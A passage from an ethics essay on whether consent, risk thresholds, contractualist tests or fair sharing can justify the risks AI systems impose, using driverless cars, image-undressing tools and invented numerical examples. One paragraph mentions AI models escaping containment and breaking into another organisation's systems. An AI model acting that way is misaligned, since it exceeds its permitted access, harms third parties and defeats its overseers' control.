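One such principle would require consent only above a certain level of risk. Toast and frisbee would fall well below it. Such a threshold looked arbitrary to Nozick, because the tradition of rights he had in mind sets no minimum size for harms that are certain to happen. It counts even stealing a penny or a pin as a violation. Hansson grants that a small chance of a great harm needn't count the same as a small harm, but he finds nothing in a theory of rights that settles where to draw the line.

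Suppose that consent is required only for risks above a one-in-500,000 chance of death. Smith describes a man who puts one bullet in one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour's head. Each revolver has six chambers, so the neighbour's chance of dying is one in 600,000. This is below the threshold, so the man would not need his neighbour's consent, yet anyone who saw him would be entitled to stop him.

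The threshold fails more seriously when a risk is spread over many people. McCarthy describes a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. He can dump it in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, or pour it into a river, which gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, he needs the neighbour's consent to use the pond but nobody's consent to use the river. Yet using the pond causes 0.00001 deaths on average, while the river causes one. If he uses the river and the risks are independent, the chance that somebody dies is about 63%.

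A widely used AI system is much more like the river. If a chatbot sometimes pushes a deluded user towards violence, the chance that it gets any particular stranger killed is tiny, probably far below any threshold high enough to permit driving. With hundreds of millions of users, the total number of deaths could still be large. A developer could even bring each person's risk below the threshold by spreading it over more people, without reducing the expected number of deaths.

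Smith proposes keeping the threshold but measuring risk by whether harm would be a normal result of the action, meaning one that needs no special explanation. If the man with the revolvers kills his neighbour, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be somewhere. If a man making toast kills his neighbour, something else must have gone wrong, such as a gas leak or faulty wiring. This test separates the two cases better than probability does. It is less useful for a new AI system, because people learn what is normal for a system largely from experience. A developer who expects the release to reveal failures can also hardly call every failure abnormal.

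### Letting the right give way

McCarthy rejects thresholds and holds that people have a right against even the smallest risks, but he allows other considerations to override it. Suppose a man needs a little of a drug to save his life, and his neighbour, who has plenty, is away on holiday. He may take some, although it belongs to her and he must compensate her afterwards. He may not take it for fun, or if she needs it to stay alive herself. McCarthy, following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, concludes that infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right.

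He measures the burden of a risk as risk analysts do, by multiplying its probability by its severity. A very small benefit is enough to justify an ordinary drive in the country. Speeding requires a much larger one, such as getting an injured person to hospital, and in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing somebody to high levels of radiation without her consent.

Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override. If a mild preference for toast over bread is enough to override a neighbour's right that nobody make toast next door, the right isn't worth much. McCarthy is willing to accept trivial infringements. He suspects that people don't take very small risks to very large numbers of people seriously enough, and counting each risk as an infringement would help to correct that. His view is attractive for AI because it lets the small complaints of a million people add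 up to a large one, whereas the threshold would have excluded each complaint separately.

But if enough good can justify a risk without consent, the individual-consent account fails, because consent is no longer necessary. Somebody also has to judge how much good is enough. If the developer decides this alone, the people exposed are in much the same position as the residents of Chandler.

McCarthy thinks that whoever imposes a risk should normally ask for consent first, even when the benefits would justify the risk, but need not always obtain it. This duty lapses if asking would be too burdensome, as it often is when nobody knows who will bear the risk or when a great many people will.

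### Consent by staying put

Staying somewhere is poor evidence of agreeing to its risks. This is a problem for an argument a developer might make instead, that people have already agreed by living where the cars drive or by going online, so the account is satisfied without asking each of them. Simons recalls John Locke's example of a man who wakes up in a room, enjoys talking to someone there, and doesn't try to leave. He doesn't know that the door is locked. He stays willingly, but he couldn't have left, so nobody can infer from his staying that he accepts the lock.

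People who live near a trial of driverless cars can move away, but moving is a burden. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that how much one person depends on another is partly a matter of how hard it would be for her to leave. A swimmer who thinks her coach takes too many chances can look for another coach. The family in Chandler could have sold their house or kept their son indoors. When the alternatives are that burdensome, staying shows at most that people would rather put up with the cars than move. If the trials spread to every city, people won't be able to avoid them by moving.

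People who post photographs online don't thereby agree to their misuse, although posting is deliberate and so looks more like agreement. A woman who posts a holiday picture on X agrees to let other people look at it. She may also know that somebody could misuse it, but knowing about a danger isn't the same as permitting it. Someone who walks home through a rough area hasn't agreed to be robbed. Friends, schools and employers also post pictures of people who never chose to appear online, and those people could avoid the risk completely only by keeping away from cameras.

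Tacit consent can work on a smaller scale. If a company runs its trial on a few streets, puts up clear signs and leaves an equally good route open, somebody who walks in anyway has probably accepted the risk, because she knows about the trial and can easily avoid it. People who live in a city or use the internet generally do not know about the trials that affect them and cannot easily avoid them.

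### When there is somebody to ask

Unanimity was impossible because one person's refusal stopped the activity for everyone, but some uses of AI don't work that way. If a user tells Grok to undress the woman in a photograph and she refuses, only that picture can't be made. Even if 99% of people refused, Grok could still edit photographs of the other 1%. There is also no mutual veto, since not making the picture endangers nobody. And the harm to her is much closer to certain than to a slight chance.

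When xAI released the feature, it couldn't know whose photographs people would choose, so it couldn't have asked them all for consent, just as Waymo couldn't ask every pedestrian. But X could have sought approval from the person pictured for each edit, so consent can apply to individual uses of a system even when it can't apply to the release. If there is no practical way to reach the person in the photograph, the system can decline to undress her, which deprives the user of almost nothing he had a right to.

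This doesn't give people control over every picture of themselves. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, can reasonably object to a fake picture of herself in a bikini, but politicians who could veto every unflattering cartoon would have too much power over their critics. Requiring individual consent makes sense only where others can respect a refusal without giving up something they are entitled to do.

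An employer can easily identify job applicants and ask for their agreement, but giving them a real choice is harder. The employer could tell each applicant that a program will score her and let her choose a human reader instead. Her refusal would take the employer some extra time and would not affect how other applicants are scored. If refusing means losing any chance of the job, her agreement counts for about as much as the Chandler family's decision not to move. With housing benefit claimants, a fraud check that people could decline would catch very few frauds. Public bodies do many things without each person's agreement, and if this check is legitimate, it must be for a reason other than consent.

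For owners of computers, the answer depends on whether anyone has chosen the target. A company that wants its model to attack a particular network can ask the owner first and, if the owner refuses, test the model elsewhere. OpenAI never chose Hugging Face as a target. Before the models escaped, Hugging Face was one of a vast number of organisations that faced a small chance of a break-in, and OpenAI couldn't have asked them all. OpenAI could have told its models not to enter any outside system without the owner's permission, but such an instruction protects owners only if the models obey it, so in practice the owners' safety depended on containment.

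The individual-consent account therefore holds only as a narrower rule. Developers and operators should normally need a person's actual agreement when a system does something to her in particular, somebody can find and ask her with reasonable effort, and her refusal need only affect her own case. The rule still applies to a developer that avoids finding out whom its system affects, if it could reasonably have found out.

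It may seem unfair that the woman in the photograph gets a veto and the pedestrian, who could lose her life, doesn't. Hansson raises a related worry about two chemicals, each of which gives cancer to an extra five in every thousand people exposed. One causes a liver cancer that other people almost never get, so doctors can tell who its victims are. The other raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%, so nobody can tell which patients would have been healthy without it. Societies usually spend much more to save people they can identify, and Hansson thinks this is hard to defend because the suffering seems the same.

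The pedestrian has no veto because her refusal would decide what everyone else on the street may do, while the woman in the photograph decides only about her own picture. The pedestrian's life still matters as much as it would if the company could find her in advance. The company needs a sufficient reason to endanger her, and the difficulty of asking her is not a sufficient reason.

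## Is it enough that people would have agreed under fair conditions?

On the hypothetical-consent account, a reason for endangering a pedestrian is sufficient if she would accept it under conditions that stop people from bending the rules in their own favour. Without such conditions, she might accept the risk from driverless cars because she owned shares in the company that makes them, or reject it because she drove a taxi. Philosophers disagree about what those conditions are, and the verdict on driverless cars can depend on which ones they choose.

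### Choosing without knowing who one is

The American philosopher John Rawls described the best-known fair conditions, which he called the original position, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People in the original position choose the rules of their future society without knowing what place they will have in it, so nobody can favour their own group.

The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar choice in the 1950s. His chooser knows how many people will hold each position and assumes an equal chance of being any one of those people. If a fifth of the population would be migrant workers, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, he assumes a 20% chance of being one. He multiplies the value of each position by his chance of holding it, adds the results, and picks the society with the highest total. Since he is equally likely to be anyone, this is also the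 society with the highest average well-being.

Rawls's chooser has no probabilities, so Rawls thought that such a person would compare the worst position in each society and choose the society where that position is least bad, a rule called maximin. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, explains that Rawls rejected Harsanyi's gamble because the choice covers a whole life and the possible outcomes include slavery. Telling a slave that the odds had been good would not show her that society had given her what she was due.

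In the agreement imagined by the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people know who they are and want to justify their conduct to each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, he counts an act as wrong if it breaks any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Someone who objects to a principle can't reasonably reject it if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

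Scanlon also compares complaints one person at a time, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing many other people a mild headache. No one with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as Ann's, so Scanlon would save her no matter how many people had headaches.

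### A driverless-car policy under each test

Suppose that a city of a million people must decide whether to replace human drivers with driverless cars. (The figures are invented.) Human drivers kill 20 pedestrians a year, and everyone runs the same risk of 20 in a million. Driverless cars would cut this to 5 in a million for almost everybody. But they are bad at recognising white canes, and the 10,000 people who use one would face a risk of 100 in a million. On average, about 6 people a year would die instead of 20.

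Harsanyi's chooser would let the cars in because his risk would be about 6 in a million with them and 20 in a million without them. The chance that he would turn out to use a cane is only 1%.

Rawls's chooser can't take that 1% into account. With the new cars, cane users are worst off, with a risk of 100 in a million. With human drivers, nobody's risk is above 20 in a million. The chooser would therefore keep human drivers, and about 14 more people would die each year. Rawls meant the original position for a society's basic institutions, so he needn't accept this result for traffic policy. Maximin also gives no clear answer if the worst position is being killed by a car, because someone will probably be killed under either policy.

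On Scanlon's test, a cane user can complain that the new cars would add 80 in a million to her risk, while anyone else can complain that keeping human drivers would leave his risk 15 in a million higher than it could be. Her complaint is stronger, and it makes no difference that 990,000 people share his. The test also requires considering alternatives. Suppose the cars could drive slowly enough to keep a cane user's risk at today's level. Other pedestrians would still get the full safety benefit, and passengers would arrive a little later. A passenger's complaint about the delay is probably weaker than a cane user's complaint about facing five times today's risk, so the city should admit the cars at the lower speed.

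### What an agreement that never happened can show

Nobody in this city has actually agreed to bear the costs of deployment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls, in *The Original Position* (1973), that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all and can't bind anyone. He imagined owning a painting without knowing its value. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

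A car company is in the same position as that disappointed buyer. A volunteer in a drug trial gives up some grounds for complaint when she consents, but the company can't treat a pedestrian as having given up any of hers just because it has worked out what she would have agreed to.

Contractualists can accept this, because they don't need the imagined agreement to bind anyone. For Scanlon, an act is wrong when nobody could justify it to each person it affects, and imagining an agreement is a way to check for such a justification. The slower cars can be justified to a cane user because they leave her as safe as before and make other people much safer. Those facts justify the cars whether or not anyone imagines an agreement.

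This answers Dworkin, but it also shows how different the test is from real consent. A person may give or refuse consent for any reason, while hypothetical agreement depends entirely on how good the reasons are. It therefore can't replace asking the woman whose photograph a user wants to edit, since she may refuse even if most reasonable people would say yes.

Hansson doubts that the original position helps with real risks at all. He argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that its participants face a peculiar kind of uncertainty, about who they are. Members of a city council know who they are but not how often a self-driving car will fail to detect a pedestrian's cane, and imagining that they might be anybody won't help them find out.

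People in the original position would also need a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about which one. Hansson argues that if all the participants use the same rule, the rule settles the matter and the contract adds nothing. If they use different rules, somebody has to show that they would still agree, and he thinks nobody has done so. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, raises a similar difficulty for more recent contractualists. People differ in how much risk they will accept, so some could reasonably reject whatever limit a theory sets. She proposes taking individual risk preferences into account. That would be easier with a drug, which cautious people can decline, than with a car that drives past everyone on the street.

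Hansson is right that the original position supplies no facts about cars. Its more modest use is to rule out accepting a danger merely because it will fall on someone else.

### Judging before or after the harm

Scanlon's test doesn't specify when people make their complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who has benefited from driving all his life. He drives to work and the shops, and buys goods delivered by road. While he is walking his dog, a car kills him through no fault of the driver's.

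An ex ante judgement is based on a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. By this standard, Bob had little to complain about, because his risk of dying this way was tiny and his benefits were large. An ex post judgement is based on what happens to the person. Bob lost his life, and no other individual would have lost as much from a ban on driving.

Scanlon took the ex post view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), but he has since moved to an ex ante view and credits Johann Frick for the change. Aaron James and Rahul Kumar have also defended ex ante versions of contractualism.

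Frick argues from an example, retold by Rüger, in which doctors choose between three vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail the other 1,000, whom the doctors have already identified through genetic tests.

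An ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1, because the other two both leave children dead and a death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick thinks that this overlooks a difference between Vaccines 2 and 3. Suppose that a full, healthy life is worth 10 to a child called Ann and that life with one paralysed leg is worth 8. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, while Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of

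0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

Someone who cared only about Ann, or only about any other one child, would choose Vaccine 2. If Ann then died, the doctors could truthfully tell her parents that they had done what was best for her on the information they had. If they had used Vaccine 3, they couldn't say this to the parents of a child for whom it was certain not to work.

A defender of the ex post view can reply that if a doctor gives Vaccine 2 to Ann alone, probably nobody dies, but if doctors give it to a million children, some are practically certain to die, and whoever chooses the vaccine knows this. Frick answers that knowing that someone will die is different from knowing of a particular child that she will.

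In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) tries another way to explain why people might accept a risk of a harm that it would be wrong to inflict on them directly. He considers giving weight to the aims that an action is consistent with, whatever the agent intends. Driving carefully through a town is consistent with aiming for everyone to get home safely, but running someone over to clear the road is not.

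### Three policies with ten expected deaths each

The two views come apart most clearly when the expected number of deaths stays the same and only the spread of the risk changes.

| People exposed | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 | A one-in-a-million risk of death | A death |
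| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | A 1% risk of death | A death |
| 10 | Certain | 10 | Certain death | A death |

If one policy kills ten people for certain, a second exposes 1,000 people to a 1% risk of death, and a third exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk, each has ten expected deaths. Someone who adds up expected deaths sees no difference between them. Ex ante, judged by the risk each person faces, someone facing certain death has a complaint 100 times as strong as someone facing a 1% risk, and a million times as strong as someone facing a one-in-a-million risk. Ex post, judged by what happens to people, the policies are practically equal, because if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 in 20,000 even under the third policy.

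The number of deaths doesn't matter on either view. Ex post, the strongest complaint is the same whether one person dies or ten. Ex ante, suppose that a system exposes each of the ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death but gives her a benefit worth that risk. Nobody then has a good complaint, although about ten people will die, much as McCarthy's river fell below the threshold. The ex ante view is stricter than a threshold in one respect, since even a tiny risk must be justified by a benefit to the person who bears it or by a stronger complaint from someone who would lose out if the risk were not imposed.

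Hansson gives an example with very unequal risks. Gas is leaking in the machine-room of a chemical factory, and only one available repairman can stop it. If the managers send him in, he has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. If they let the gas out instead, he is safe, but each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.001 chance of dying from it. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths, and letting the gas out means 10.

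Harsanyi's chooser would send the repairman in. With an equal chance of being any of the 10,001 people, the chooser would have about a 0.00009 chance of dying if the repairman went and about a 0.001 chance if the managers released the gas. An ex ante contractualist would release the gas, because the repairman's complaint is 900 times as strong as any neighbour's. Ex post, sending the repairman in would probably kill him, and releasing the gas would probably kill at least one neighbour. When the worst harms on each side are equal, Scanlon lets the number of people harmed break the tie, so the repairman would be sent in.

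Hansson concludes only that a rational person may refuse to put so much risk on one man, even though more people would probably die. That limited conclusion seems right. But if a million people lived nearby and each faced the same 0.001 risk, releasing the gas would kill about a thousand of them, and the repairman would still have the strongest ex ante complaint. Few people would accept a thousand deaths to spare him. The managers could also ask him to take the risk, and if he volunteers, most of the difficulty disappears.

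### When data show who is at risk

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, describes a flu vaccine that kills one in every million people who receive it. If ten million people receive it, each faces a tiny risk, and about ten will die. Fried thinks it makes no sense for the verdict to depend on which of these descriptions of the same programme somebody uses, and she accuses Lenman of this mistake. He excuses an individual driver because the risk from one trip is so small, but he holds a government that sets speed limits to a stricter standard because, over a whole population, some people are certain to get hurt.

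James gives a better reason for treating the two differently. A driver going to the shops may be unable to do anything sensible about so small a risk on one trip. An authority can see the pattern across thousands of trips and adjust the rules. An AI company is more like the authority, because it decides how every copy of a system will behave and can study what happens across all of them. It therefore can't excuse itself by pointing to the tiny risk in a single conversation.

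Ex ante verdicts can also change as people learn more. The philosopher Frances Kamm asks whether a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian they kill, and many people say yes. She then asks whether the town may forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in front of him if the five patients would die because he braked. Many people say no, although the numbers are the same. According to Fried, Lenman explains this by arguing that a policy has to be acceptable to each person at every moment, and the pedestrian in front of the ambulance can no longer accept this one.

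Iterative deployment deliberately produces this kind of knowledge. When driverless cars first arrive in a city, perhaps nobody knows that they fail to recognise white canes. Everyone's risk looks the same, so the release passes the ex ante test. After some crashes the company finds the pattern, and cane users then have a strong complaint against the same software. This is partly a good result, because the company can now protect them. But it also gives the company a reason not to check which pedestrians its cars fail to recognise, since without that information no pedestrian can show that she is in more danger than the rest.

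Frick would let doctors use a vaccine without first paying for a very expensive test to find out which children it would fail, as long as the limit on spending was itself justifiable. Testing how a car responds to a white cane costs very little, so a company that skipped the test could hardly use cost as an excuse.

Rüger thinks it is arbitrary to let the verdict depend on who knows what. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes somebody else choose whom he shoots at. One box is made of ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill the person inside, Zeta. The other 25 are made of thick glass, which will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure the people inside. If the chooser can see where Zeta is, contractualists of either kind will save her, because the complaints of the other 25 can't add up to outweigh a death.

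Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a disfigured one 9.5, each hostage's life has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist must now let him kill someone, though only what people can see has changed. Rüger concludes that contractualists should keep an ex post view and amend it.

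We may also know who would suffer one harm but not who would suffer the other. In an example by Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred workers are in a field with an unexploded mine. The only person who can disarm it is not one of them, and she will certainly catch pneumonia if she does. If she doesn't, one of the workers will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has a 1% chance of being injured, so his ex ante complaint, which is discounted by that chance, is only a tenth as strong as hers. This implies that she may leave the mine where it is, which hardly anyone accepts.

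Fixing a dangerous fault in an AI system could raise the same problem. The engineers would certainly lose their holiday, while each person who might get hurt faces only a tiny risk, so the engineers may have a stronger complaint than any one of those people. James suggests treating the mine as a case of easy rescue, in which nobody discounts the workers' claims on the grounds that any of them could be the victim. That gives the right answer, but it comes close to adding their risks together.

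### Does the ex post view forbid driving?

If Bob can reject driving because a car killed him, somebody can reject nearly every useful activity. Fried calls this "moral gridlock", a term borrowed from the economist and philosopher John Broome. It is the paralysis problem again, except that the people with a veto are imaginary and know in advance that they will be the victims.

Scanlon recognized the difficulty in 1998. He thought it "too confining" to forbid everything that might seriously injure someone, and asked only that people take reasonable precautions. He also held that television engineers must rescue Jones, a technician in severe pain under some transmission equipment, even if this interrupts a World Cup match for hundreds of millions of viewers. Yet he would allow a company to build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though some of its workers will probably suffer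 injuries as bad as Jones's.

Fried objects that small benefits to many viewers now outweigh serious injuries to a few workers, which is what comparing complaints one at a time was supposed to prevent. The cases differ in that the workers have agreed to a dangerous job and nobody is refusing to help a man in pain. But a bystander hit by metal falling from a tower has made no such agreement, and Scanlon's appeal to precautions has to cover her too.

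She argues more broadly that contractualists end up adding harms across people whichever view they take. If everyone faces the same risks and benefits, the policy with the best prospects for each person also has the best expected total, so ex ante contractualists usually reach the same verdict as someone who adds up harms and benefits. Ex post contractualists avoid gridlock only by counting how many people are harmed, as Scanlon's tie-breaking rule does. Since almost anything people do might kill somebody, nearly every choice has a possible death on each side, and contractualists would have to decide nearly every case by counting.

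Some contractualists would limit their theory to harms that are certain to happen and leave risks to ordinary calculation. Fried replies that hardly any harm is certain beforehand, since even a loaded gun may misfire, so their theory would apply to almost nothing.

Fried is largely right about cases where everyone faces the same prospects. If driverless cars made every pedestrian in the city equally safer, an ex ante contractualist would admit them for much the same reason as someone counting deaths. But the two disagree when some people's prospects are worse than others', as with the cane users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology and lives under a flight path. He runs a small risk from falling debris and gets nothing he values from air travel. A contractualist might answer him with an argument from reciprocity, pointing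 to other risks he imposes and other freedoms he enjoys.

Fried accepts that unequal prospects matter but thinks such cases are exceptional, because people seldom know in advance who will do worse than average. Her later chapter *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* likewise limits ex ante contractualism to a few stylised cases. But AI developers can sometimes tell in advance who is likely to get hurt.

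### People whom an image tool is likely to target

It was easy to foresee that women and girls would be the main targets of a tool that undresses people in photographs, but a developer who looks only at the average risk can still overlook how exposed they are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that teenage girls are 3% of the population and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year of appearing in a fake sexual picture, while everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average is about 1 in 2,500, the figure Harsanyi's chooser would use. An actual teenage girl faces 25 times that risk, even if she has never used the tool.

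Under Scanlon's test, we would compare the victim's complaint with the strongest one on the other side. If the developer removes the undressing feature, a user loses the chance to make sexual pictures of people who haven't agreed to them. That complaint is very weak, however many users share it. Harsanyi's chooser would probably reject the feature too, since it gives users so little and does its victims so much harm.

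A general photo editor is harder to judge. Millions of people use one to remove a stranger from a holiday picture or repair an old family portrait, and a few get past the safeguards to make sexual fakes. Girls and women still bear most of the remaining risk. Fried discusses a similar problem with a toxic waste dump. It does the least damage to total land values if the authorities put it near a poor town, which she calls Poorville. The town's residents then bear most of the danger and get no more than an ordinary share of the benefits.

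One response is to pay them, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines the role of compensation in justifying routine risks of this kind. But money only partly answers the complaint of someone who doesn't want the dump there at all. Fried is sympathetic to giving a group of such people a veto when it would be severely harmed and everyone else could tolerate a refusal. Few people could accept a veto on all photo editors, but a veto on weak safeguards would burden users much less, since the main drawback for them would be that the editor sometimes refused a harmless request.

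Scanlon also allows complaints about how a policy distributes a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rule that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. People can reject the racial rule because it treats their race as a reason to burden them. Similarly, if the developer of a photo editor knows that its users target women and leaves the safeguards weak because stricter ones would annoy those users, the women can object to that disregard as well as to the pictures, even though the developer didn't choose them as targets.

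Scanlon sets individual preferences aside and asks what people in a given position generally have reason to want. On his view, the developer can't answer the complaint by pointing out that some women don't mind such pictures, or that a particular politician objects to every unflattering image of herself. People generally have strong reason not to want strangers to circulate fake sexual pictures of them. A girl can make that complaint before the release, when she knows only that she belongs to the group most at risk, and afterwards, when a picture of her is going round her school.

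## Are the risks and benefits fairly shared?

The girl whose faked picture goes round her school may also use a chatbot for her homework, and AI may one day help a doctor find a tumour early enough to save her. On the fair-distribution account, a developer may expose her to the risk of such a picture only if that risk is part of a system that benefits her more than it harms her and gives her a fair share of what everyone gains. The developer doesn't need her consent, but showing that AI does more good than harm in total isn't enough.

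### Hansson's equitable system

Hansson starts from a right not to have one's health or property put at risk by other people's actions. Other considerations can override this right, since otherwise nobody could drive through a town, but he doesn't think they cancel it. He calls the question of when they override it the exemption problem, and works towards an answer by trying one rule after another.

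The first rule would allow any risk that a benefit outweighs. Risk analysts reason roughly this way, but the flaw is that the benefit can go to someone other than the people at risk. Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden that makes the country as a whole better off. The people who live beside it breathe all the pollution but get a much smaller share of the money.

If the benefit had to go to the person exposed to the risk, though, she could stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's drive through Stockholm is of no use to her. Hansson therefore lets people trade risks. She and the stranger accept the risk of each other's driving, and both are better off than if neither could drive. Hansson then extends the trade to different kinds of risk. A woman may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, and buy the product of a distant factory whose fumes other people breathe.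 If one of those people buys what her local factory makes, the two have in effect exchanged risks.

Even this would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and lives barely better than it would outside society, while another class lives in safety. Hansson's final rule therefore allows exposing a person to risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

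He calls this rule preliminary and doesn't define a fair share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a system may have to remove, or make up for, inequalities caused by disease and disability. If so, a city that allowed in driverless cars that were bad at recognising white canes would owe cane users something extra.

The choice of rule also changes what a developer has to prove. The first rule requires good reasons for accepting the risk, while the last requires good reasons for exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms Smith. The developer can't get those reasons from a national average.

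### Risks that run both ways

Part of the answer to Ms Smith may be that she endangers other people too. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972), a paper on accident law, separates the risks that people impose on each other from one-way risks. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, but a pilot also endangers the families in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger him. Fletcher held that everyone has a right to roughly the same security. People must therefore put up with ordinary mutual risks, but someone hurt by a one-way risk is entitled to compensation, unless the person who imposed it has an excuse. Fletcher wouldn't necessarily ban the flight, because society may need to spread some risks unequally.

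A driverless taxi and a human driver are much like the two pilots, but a driverless taxi and a pedestrian are more like the plane and the house, because the pedestrian can do little harm to anyone inside the car. With an image editor, one side bears almost all the risk.

Whether a risk is mutual can depend on what the neighbours do. Fletcher discusses an English case in which water from a man's new reservoir flooded the coal mine next door, and the mine owner won. Fletcher thinks the mine owner should have lost if the reservoir had been in textile country, among other people's mills and dams. By the same reasoning, the risk a company imposes by letting AI agents operate freely on the internet is one-way while few others do so and becomes mutual once nearly everyone does.

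Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, points out that speeding on Californian freeways may be common enough to count as a mutual risk, which does not make it acceptable. Similarly, if every company ran careless agents, they would all endanger each other equally and be worse off than if they took care.

Hurd's main objection is that nobody can say when two different risks match. Suppose one neighbour keeps an ocelot, a wild cat that pounces from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Both create "risks from above", but so do people who play golf or keep pigeons. Fletcher saw the difficulty himself, since he thought one man's dog might offset his neighbour's cat but wasn't sure about a car and a bicycle.

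Asking only whether risk is mutual also leaves out who benefits. A blind man who takes a driverless taxi to work every day endangers nobody, so the risk to him as a pedestrian runs one way, yet he may gain more from the cars than anyone else in the city. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that two considerations override the question of who endangers whom: how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, likewise wants accident law to pay more attention to how fairly people share the benefits and burdens of risky activities.

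Hansson's rule works better here because it compares a person's benefits with her own risks, without requiring her risks to match anyone else's. Fletcher's distinction still helps identify people whose risks are likely to outweigh their benefits, because someone who imposes no risk of a given kind often doesn't take part in the activity and so misses its most direct benefits.

### Eight million users and two million non-users

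Suppose that eight million people use an AI system and two million don't. (The figures are invented.) Each user gains 100 and faces a one-in-a-million risk of a harm valued at 10 million. The risk costs her

0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10,

so she comes out 90 ahead. Non-users gain nothing and face a risk of four in a million, perhaps because they can't change the settings or check what the system does with their data. Each of them loses 40. In total, the users gain 720 million and the non-users lose 80 million, which leaves a surplus of 640 million even though every non-user is worse off.

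About 16 people will suffer the harm, eight from each group, although non-users are only a fifth of the population.

Standard cost-benefit analysis approves the release because the net benefit, 640 million, is positive. On Hansson's account, the release is unacceptable unless something else in the system makes up for the 40 that each non-user loses.

The users themselves could compensate the non-users. Paying each non-user 40 would cost 80 million, or 10 per user. The payment only moves money from some people to others, so the total doesn't change and the result of the cost-benefit analysis is the same. For Hansson the payment matters a great deal, but 40 isn't quite enough, because it leaves a non-user exactly where she would have been without the system, and his rule requires that she gain.

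| Payment to each non-user | Each user's net gain | Each non-user's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | −40 | 640 million |
| 40 | 80 | 0 | 640 million |
| 104 | 64 | 64 | 640 million |

A payment of 41 would put her ahead by 1 while users kept almost 80 each, which looks rather like Hansson's society with two classes. A payment of 104 would give everyone an equal gain. Users might object that they pay for the system and work to learn it, while non-users do neither. But non-users carry four times the risk, and nobody asked for their consent. A fair payment is probably between 41 and 104, but Hansson's rule doesn't determine the exact amount.

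Paying non-users for risk in advance doesn't prevent any of the harm. Eight of them will still lose 10 million each, having received only a small payment. The same 80 million would, on average, be enough to compensate those eight in full, if money can make up for the harm at all.

Hurd criticises Fletcher's reasoning because she thinks it leads to advance payment. To work out what a pit bull owner and his neighbour owe each other, somebody would also have to count the risks from the neighbour's tractor, his pond and his child's boomerang. The accounting would be easier for an AI developer, which imposes similar risks on millions of people and can study those risks together. But the developer would still have to find the non-users, whose account details it doesn't have.

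### Who uses AI, and who bears its failures

In the example, four in five people use the system. Worldwide, Microsoft estimates that only 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI between April and June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the Global North (the wealthy, industrialised countries) and 16.2% in the Global South.

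The gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew from 12.1 percentage points in the previous quarter to 12.6. People in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI in both quarters, so the relative gap hardly changed. The percentages also imply that about two-thirds of all users live in the Global South, because its population is much larger. Use varies widely among rich countries too. Microsoft (2026) put it at 42.2% in Britain and 31.3% in the United States for the first quarter, so most working-age Americans did not use AI.

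These figures count anyone who used such a product during the quarter. Microsoft calculated them from its own product data, adjusting for its market share and for how many people are online (*The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 2026). They are probably least reliable in countries where few people use Microsoft's products.

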